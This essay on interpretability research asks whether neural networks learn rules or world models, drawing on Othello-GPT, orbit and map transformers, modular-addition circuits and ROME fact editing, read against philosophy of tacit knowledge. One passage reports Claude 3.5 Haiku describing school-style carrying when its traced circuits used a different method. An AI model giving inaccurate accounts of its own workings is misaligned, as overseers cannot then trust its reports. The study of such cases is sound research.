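Linguists still disagree about how to state many rules of English, so it is hard to say exactly what a language model would have to know. The rules of a board game and Newton's law of gravitation can be stated exactly, so researchers have trained networks on games and on orbits, where they can look separately for the state of a system and the law that governs it. The state is the system's condition at one moment, such as which discs are on the board or where a planet is. The law determines which moves a given board allows, or how strongly the sun pulls on a planet at a given distance.

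### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. The training data did not include the board, the colours, the rules or the grid layout of the squares.

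On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that Othello-GPT "must have internalized some regularities in the game rules". That seems right, but the regularities could be the full rule for legal moves or a large number of narrower patterns.

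Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time. They also probed a version of the network trained on a much smaller set of tournament games. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
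| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves even if the network had not. But on the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one, so training must have made the board much easier to recover.

The researchers tested whether the network used this information by choosing a square and adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

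It worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized the right moves for those boards. The process that turns the encoded board into predictions must therefore work on unfamiliar boards too, though it might do so by recognizing familiar lines of discs in them.

### Mine and yours

The linear probe's poor results suggested that the network encoded the board in some complicated form, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced them to the probe's labels. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With the labels "black" and "white", it reached only 75%.

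A small example shows why changing the labels can matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white otherwise. Suppose the activation consists of only these two numbers. A linear probe computes am + ct + b, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

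For black discs, a + c + b and −a − c + b must both be positive. Their sum is 2b, so b must be positive. For white discs, a − c + b and −a + c + b must both be negative. Their sum is also 2b, so b must also be negative, which is impossible. No linear probe can therefore recover the colour from these two numbers, although m alone is enough to determine whose disc it is.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

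A network can encode the board and use it without relying on it for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the remaining squares become legal, so a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board may be enough. But changing the encoded board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

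*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines a network as using a "world model" if its computation passes through a representation of the process behind its data. Othello-GPT meets this condition fairly well early in the game and perhaps less well near the end. Even if it met the condition perfectly, that would not show how it gets from the board to the legal moves.

### One rule or hundreds of patterns

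The rule for legal moves in Othello is the same everywhere on the board, so a person can state it in one sentence. It can also be written as a list of patterns that covers every playable square, direction and length of line. For example, a move is legal if its square is empty, the next square along some diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds the player's own. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns in total. A network could predict legal moves by checking for each pattern separately.

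The evidence suggests that Othello-GPT uses narrow heuristics to update its encoding of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such neuron, found in earlier work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often correct, because the new disc may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But the neuron responds regardless of who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result. It also does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The researchers who found it thought that the network most likely relied on a large collection of such heuristics, though they could not rule out a single general procedure alongside them.

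Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active each neuron would be. In the layer they describe in most detail, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these 913 neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal. The other neurons in the layer may take part in computations spread over many neurons, or follow rules too long for the trees to capture.

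They then tested whether the neurons had the effects that the trees predicted. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal and disabled the neurons that responded to one of them. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when only the pattern those neurons responded to was present, compared with 8% when only the other pattern was present. So the neurons contribute to recognizing the patterns they respond to. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

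By Davies's standard, each of these neurons may be a causal common factor for one small rule, since it responds to its pattern in a vast number of games. The network would then tacitly know many rules about particular squares but not the general rule about trapping discs. It would resemble the reader who has separate mechanisms for "ba" and "be" but none for initial "b".

That conclusion may not follow. The network's eight layers process the whole board at once, so it can't check the squares one after another. It also can't replay the game move by move, because that would take about 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out. An engineer who knew the rule might still have to build a separate copy of it for every part of the board. The many local patterns could therefore be how a network of this kind implements one general rule.

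I think this objection has some force, but exact copies of the rule would not make the mistake that the A4 neuron makes. To distinguish copies from a shared mechanism, one could also train Othello-GPT further on games in which diagonal lines no longer count in one corner of the board, then test its predictions in the other corners. If those predictions changed too, this would be evidence of a shared mechanism, much as relearning "bat" restores all of Syst's "b" strings. If they stayed the same, the copies would be independent, even if an engineer could describe them all with one short rule.

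### Two routes to the same corner

Another way to test what a network has learned is to compare different histories that lead to the same state. Two Othello games may reach the same board by different moves, and the same next moves are legal in both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test that needs no access to a network's activations.

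They first showed why checking one move at a time is too easy a test. In a game like Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that gives all seven equal probability in every position will choose a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it doesn't track the board at all.

The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" used transformers trained on routes between intersections in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

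To test whether a network treated two routes to the same state alike, the researchers chose a destination and two routes to the same current intersection. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route. The network passed only if it also gave every direction in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. A second test used routes that led to different states. Some continuations were legal from only one of those states, and the test measured how many of them the network could tell apart.

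| Training routes | Probe recovers current intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each direction a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one chosen at random. A driver with a map could easily recover from this, but the two networks trained on shortest routes almost never reached the destination by a valid route. A linear probe could usually decode their current location, so the failures came from how the networks used that information or from other information they lacked.

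The same-state test is strict. If each continuation had 40 directions, the network would have to get all 1,200 right to pass. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each direction wrong, independently of the others, it would fail about 70% of the time. The score also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the score of the network trained on random walks from about 50% to 79%. A network with a mostly accurate map could therefore score low because of rare mistakes.

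Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes generated by the random-walk network. The map contained impossible streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, and this map was much closer to the real one. So the network probably wasn't just making occasional errors while following an accurate map, though it still handled most detours well.

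The two Othello networks from Li and colleagues performed very differently on the same tests. When different move sequences led to the same board, the network trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time, and the one trained on tournament games almost never did. With random detours at 10% of moves, the random-game network still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the tournament network. A nonlinear probe could decode the board from both, with error rates of 1.7% for the random-game network and 9.4% for the tournament network. Those error rates alone would not have predicted such a large difference in behaviour.

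But passing these tests doesn't show that a network has one general rule. The network trained on random games passed, although it seems to rely on many local patterns. If those patterns almost always produce the right moves, the network will treat two histories alike whenever they lead to the same board. The tests can detect a network that doesn't track the state reliably, but they can't distinguish a network that uses a single rule from one that uses a sufficiently complete set of local patterns.

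### From orbits to forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether networks could apply what they had learned to a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. The transformer predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

This success alone does not show that the network had learned Newton's law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately by describing them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applied to much else:

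F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network might predict orbits by continuing a curve, as one can with Kepler's ellipses, without calculating a force.

The researchers used fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained network on a new task, usually with far fewer examples. Many different patterns fit a small set of examples, so the network's outputs on new cases reveal which patterns it tends to produce, known as its "inductive bias". If the network had organized its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, its predictions of new quantities should tend to be based on them.

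They therefore invented 100 simple quantities, each a weighted sum of the numbers that make up a planet's state. For each quantity, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples and had it predict that quantity at points it had not seen. They then compared the predictions for pairs of points across the 100 copies. A network that relied on the state should give similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different ones. For comparison, they also trained simple models that received the true state directly. The transformer did badly by comparison, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

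They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. When they gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated this for the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance.

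The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. A list of positions therefore gives very little information about the mass and might not be enough to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test solar system in the training data, which left only distance to explain the changes in force within a system. They also tried training on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the formula was still wrong.

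The program did recover Newton's law in all five samples when it analysed the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state. But that model contained no law of gravitation. It found the two training points with the most similar states and averaged their forces. So a network could pass this test by having the right state in an accessible form, even without a mechanism for Newton's law. The transformer's failure is evidence that it did not rely on the state in that form, which is a more basic problem than lacking the law.

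The Othello results in the same study are mixed. The researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. They then scored how consistently each network gave the same answer for two games that led to the same board, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. This suggests that it groups boards by what matters for the task it was trained on.

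But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, with far more training data, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Its earlier training had taught it something useful about the board. Transfer to a new task can be partial, and the result depends on the task and the number of examples.

### Giving the network a shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed largely because of how it received its data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins rather than as a number. Each bin started with a random embedding, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. A linear probe on these embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Without precise positions, the network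 could hardly calculate distances or forces.

In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates directly and added noise during training to make long predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, it recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network "Keplerian" and the second "Newtonian". The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so more accurate predictions don't necessarily mean that a network is more Newtonian.

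The experiment is good evidence that a network's design affects which quantities it encodes. But recovering a force at each point is still decoding a state. Newton's law describes how force depends on mass and distance in general. In these simulations every planet orbited the same kind of sun, so the network did not need to learn how the force varies with mass. The researchers say that the network "knows" the force but cannot produce Newton's equations.

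Some of this result may also follow from the task. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

If a network sees only two of a planet's positions and accurately predicts the next, a weighted sum of the three could give the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A linear probe can compute such a sum. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* proposes checks to exclude world models that are a trivial consequence of a network's data or task, and such checks seem necessary here. The probe could also recover the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions, so the weighted sum can't fully explain the probe's success. If changing the encoded force moved the planet's predicted position accordingly, that would be better evidence that the network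 uses the force.

### Failing to transfer and being isolated

The orbit network's failure resembles the isolation that Stich attributed to stored rules of grammar. The network predicts orbits very well, but whatever allows it to do so helped little with forces and so seems to be unavailable for other purposes.

The comparison between fine-tuning and inference is limited because inference draws on what someone already believes, while fine-tuning changes the network's weights. A network that succeeded after fine-tuning might have learned the rule during it, and one that failed might have lost or bypassed a rule it had before. The test measures how earlier training affects later learning, whereas Stich was interested in how existing states combine without further training.

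Stich assumes that the rule is stored and argues that it is too isolated to be a belief. Vafa and colleagues take the network's failure to transfer as evidence that it never developed a model of Newtonian mechanics. But a stored rule that was completely isolated would also fail to transfer, so researchers would have to look for the mechanism inside the network to tell whether the rule is isolated or absent.

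On Davies's account, the network could have tacit knowledge of the law of gravity if a single mechanism calculated the pull of gravity for every orbit it predicted, even if that mechanism never helped with anything else. The different formulas for different samples don't rule out such a mechanism, because they describe the forces the network predicted after fine-tuning, not how it predicted orbits before.

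People, too, can know a rule without applying it to a new task. A student who knows Newton's law may fail to use it on an exam question that never mentions gravity. Vafa and colleagues report something similar with three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet and the sun but called the force values only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so their poor predictions hardly show that they never learned it.

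This objection is weaker for the orbit network. The network failed with forces and also across 100 simpler quantities, whereas a student who knows a law can usually apply it to at least some unfamiliar problems. The student can also state the law, which is a separate reason to think she knows it. With a language model, one could repeat the experiment and mention that the outcomes are forces. If its predictions improved sharply, the model had probably known the law but had not applied it. The orbit network can't be tested this way because it takes in only coordinates.

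## Addition by recovered algorithm and by reported algorithm

Vafa and colleagues judged their orbit network by what it could learn next, without working out how it predicted an orbit. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole procedure used by a small network that does one kind of addition, so that network is a good candidate for knowing a rule it cannot state. Anthropic's model Claude, by contrast, can state a rule for addition but seems to add in another way.

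### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

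A clock face does the same kind of addition modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, and one can find this by adding angles. The network gives the number a the position (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the positions of a and b in the way that two trigonometric identities describe:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

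sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Each possible answer c gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a clock face, w is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the position of 1, at 30°. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

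With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would be hard to tell apart. If k were 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network instead uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

### Evidence for the procedure

One can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, and a list with no particular structure would need most of the 56 available frequencies. The network's embeddings had substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the answers lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

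Along those ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. This is a form of decoding, but the directions came from the network's weights, so they were already known to feed into its answers, unlike directions found by an ordinary probe.

They also removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, which raised the prediction error from almost zero to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Removing everything except the ten directions halved the original error. A look-up table should behave differently, because there is no reason for thousands of separately stored answers to depend on the same ten directions. The network uses each circle in every sum, so it has what Davies called causal common factors.

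Early in training, the network got all the training pairs right but most new pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz think it can be compared to human "eureka" moments, partly because other researchers found that a network's internal complexity falls just as it begins to generalize.

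Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was more gradual. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies, but its answers to new pairs remained poor. It shed the memorized answers only after that. Training constantly pushed the network towards smaller weights, and the circuit needed less weight than the memorized answers did. Without this or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

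Shortly before the improvement, the network resembled Syst in that it contained much of the mechanism for addition, and List in that it still failed on most new sums. On Davies's account, it may already have had some tacit knowledge of the rule that did not yet show in its answers, much as Chomsky thought that a speaker's performance can fail to reflect her competence.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn this kind of addition in more than one way. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply values together. It seemed to use the procedure just described, which they call the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention to weight all input positions equally. This network also arranged the numbers in circles and got every answer right, but it seemed to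 average the two numbers' points on a circle instead of adding their angles.

On a clock face, the average of the positions of 10 and 3 lies 15° clockwise from 12, and the average for 6 and 7 lies at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the correct answer to both sums. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by computing which thin slice of the circle the average falls in. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza.

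The Pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers opposite each other on the clock face. The average of the positions of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

This weakness also affects the scores. A single Pizza circle multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the correct answer scores only 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 6 and 7. A Clock circle gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only its three main circles, this network got 91% of sums right, while the one with ordinary attention still got them all right.

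This seems to be a partial answer to Quine's challenge. The two networks give the same answer to every sum, yet internal measurements support different accounts of how they reach it. But the Clock and the Pizza are rival procedures for a single rule, so they are closer to the rival ways of using one grammar that Stich raised against Fodor than to Quine's rival grammars. Davies would probably credit both networks with tacit knowledge of the same rule, since each network uses a few circles for all its sums.

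Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also dispute how different the networks are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they reanalysed two of the original networks and trained hundreds more. In both designs, they found that a typical first-layer neuron adds two matching waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. These sums give the Pizza's averages, even in the networks that were supposed to be Clocks. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

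*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that would cover both procedures. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the circles together single one out. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

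More measurements could settle what the first-layer neurons compute, but not how much detail a description must include before two networks count as following different algorithms. Evans and Davies face the same difficulty when they match a theory to a speaker's inner causes, because a coarse theory and a detailed one may both match.

### Circles in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar mechanisms in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text. The models got between 77% and 98% of sums right when both numbers were below 100. Their activations represented each number as a point on a helix, which combined the number's size, along a straight line, with its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

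The researchers changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then restored the original activation to see how far the model moved back towards the original answer. Restoring only a helix described by nine numbers had 86% of the effect of restoring the full activation. Deleting the helix did about as much harm as deleting the whole activation.

The deletion shows that GPT-J uses the helix, but not that it has a general mechanism for adding, because damaging the input would also spoil a look-up table's answers. Better evidence is that a helix for the *sum* appears at the position where the model must answer, and that restoring it pushes the model towards the correct answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use a form of the Clock.

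Other findings suggest a less unified process. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and uses interventions to confirm that they affect the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations on three of five other numerical tasks, including division, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

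### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found paths that work in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

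This method doesn't require carrying, because the estimate already includes the extra ten. But the estimate must be within 5 of the correct sum. If it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, which is the method taught in schools. They also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas a separate learning process produced the circuits that add.

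To trace these paths, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for part of the model that uses 30 million features, many of them interpretable, in place of neurons. They then drew a graph of how the features active on a given prompt affect one another and the answer. Because the real model may work differently, they tested hypotheses drawn from the graph by intervening on the model itself.

For this sum, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The path for last digits shut down and the model answered 98, but the estimate of about 92 barely changed. This is evidence against carrying, since someone who carries can't finish the tens until she has added the ones.

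The answer 98 is consistent with carrying, because 9 plus 9 is 18, which also leaves 1 to carry. A more informative experiment would replace the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "1 plus 2". The model should then answer 93 if the estimate and the last digit are independent, but 83 if it carries, because 1 plus 2 leaves nothing to carry.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and do not explain them. The model could have a carrying mechanism that the graphs leave out, although the interventions make it unlikely that the model relied on one here. Because the graph traces only the answer 95, the account of where the model's explanation came from is a reasonable guess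 rather than a result.

The researchers found that the feature for "6 plus 9" has many uses. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time of 6 minutes past the hour. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. In a different problem, (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the sum 9 as an intermediate step towards 27.

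### Which rule does each of them know?

Nanda and colleagues' network meets most of Davies's standard. Its mechanism is general, the rule is true, and the network didn't arrive at it by luck, since training runs from different random starting points also produced networks that generalized. It is doubtful, though, that the network's inputs and outputs represent something, as Davies also requires. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps correct sums correct, so 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether a symbol stands for 1 or 2, which depends on how the researchers use the symbols.

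A mechanism of this kind can also multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found no simple structure in such networks because they had looked for the waves that suit addition. Waves suited to multiplication reveal a simple structure, in which the network treats each number as a power of one fixed number and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The same circles could serve addition or multiplication, depending on what the symbols stand for. The claim that the network tacitly knows a rule of *addition* therefore relies on the researchers' interpretation as well as on the network's mechanism.

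By Stich's standard, the network does not believe the rule, though it fails the standard for a different reason than the speaker does. The network has no beliefs for a rule to combine with, so calling its mechanism isolated would be misleading. The mechanism still isn't a belief, and the network has no way to report a rule, so it has tacit knowledge at most.

Claude is more like Stich's linguist, who believes a rule and also has a separate system that produces her speech. Claude can state the carrying rule, and it could probably apply the rule if it wrote out its working, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Its false explanation doesn't show that it lacks the rule. Someone who knows how to carry might add 36 and 59 by taking 1 from 36 + 60, then mistakenly say she carried when asked how she did it.

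The explanation does fail as a report of the mechanism that produced 95. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the inner state it describes, and Claude's is inaccurate. Even an accurate report would not have been enough, because successful self-reports can have explanations other than introspection, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses. By Stich's test of access, then, Claude does not believe it used the method that it did use.

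It is less clear whether Claude tacitly knows that method. The feature for "6 plus 9" is a causal common factor for a small rule, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which covers 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Claude also uses the feature in citations and tables, so it is less isolated than a rule of grammar that serves only language, although it still contributes only to working out numbers. Children memorize small sums too, so memorizing them doesn't rule out knowing how to add. But children also learn a general way to combine the columns, and Claude would need a general way to combine an estimate with a last digit. A trace of one sum can't establish that Claude combines them in the same way for every sum.

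If Claude has beliefs at all, the carrying method it reports is the better candidate for a rule it knows in the ordinary sense, and the parallel method recovered from its activations is at most something it knows tacitly. If Claude knows how to carry, it should be able to find the mistake in a pupil's written working. But when it answers immediately, its own mistakes should be the kind the parallel method produces. Forgetting to carry makes an answer ten too low, and only when the last digits add up to ten or more. In the parallel method, a poor estimate could make any sum ten too low or ten too high.

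## Edited facts and stated rules

Claude gave an inaccurate explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. Even an accurate explanation could have shown at most access, one of Stich's two marks of belief, and not the other, integration. Researchers have tested language models for both marks, mostly with single facts. Facts are easier to work with than rules because researchers can change a fact and then check whether everything that depends on it changes too.

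### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran the model three times on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the same noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. If this helped the model recover the answer, the activation carried information that mattered to the answer.

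On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer's activation at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect depended on the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each word position separately, and little on attention.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these parts work like a memory. The activation for a subject serves as a key, and multiplying it by the layer's weights retrieves a value that carries facts about the subject. To change a fact with their method, ROME, they searched for a value that would make the model give the new answer, then altered the weights so that the subject's key retrieved it.

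Here is a simplified version in which each value is a single number. The weights w retrieve w·k for the key k, and to make them retrieve v instead, one replaces them with

w′ = w + ((v − w·k) / (k·k)) k.

Suppose w is (4, −4) and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0). The key retrieves 4, which stands for Paris. To make it retrieve 1, which stands for Berlin, the edit changes w to (1, −4). Another building's key, (0, 1), retrieves −4 before and after the edit, but a key of (0.6, 0.8) retrieves −0.8 before and −2.6 after. An edit can therefore disturb other facts whose keys overlap with the target's key. The full method reduces this interference by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

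The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was a paraphrase. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before. Ordinary fine-tuning affected related subjects far more. On GPT-J, the new answer also carried over to 97% of paraphrases, but the share of related subjects with the right answer fell from 83% to 10%.

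The edits affected longer passages too. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit.

Budding considers these results preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge, because a single change altered the answers to differently worded prompts and left other facts mostly intact, which suggests a causal common factor. In her example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin also generates text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

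### Overwriting a fact without finding it

The paraphrases were an easy test in one respect. They all kept the subject's exact name, and ROME attaches the new value to the activation at the end of that name.

A more serious problem is that the edit might have created the common factor. List, the reader that stores 125 pronunciations separately, has no shared mechanism for the 25 strings that begin with "b". An engineer could change all 25 by adding a connection from the input unit for initial "b" to the sound /d/, strong enough to override the stored pronunciations. The strings would then share a mechanism, but only because the engineer added it.

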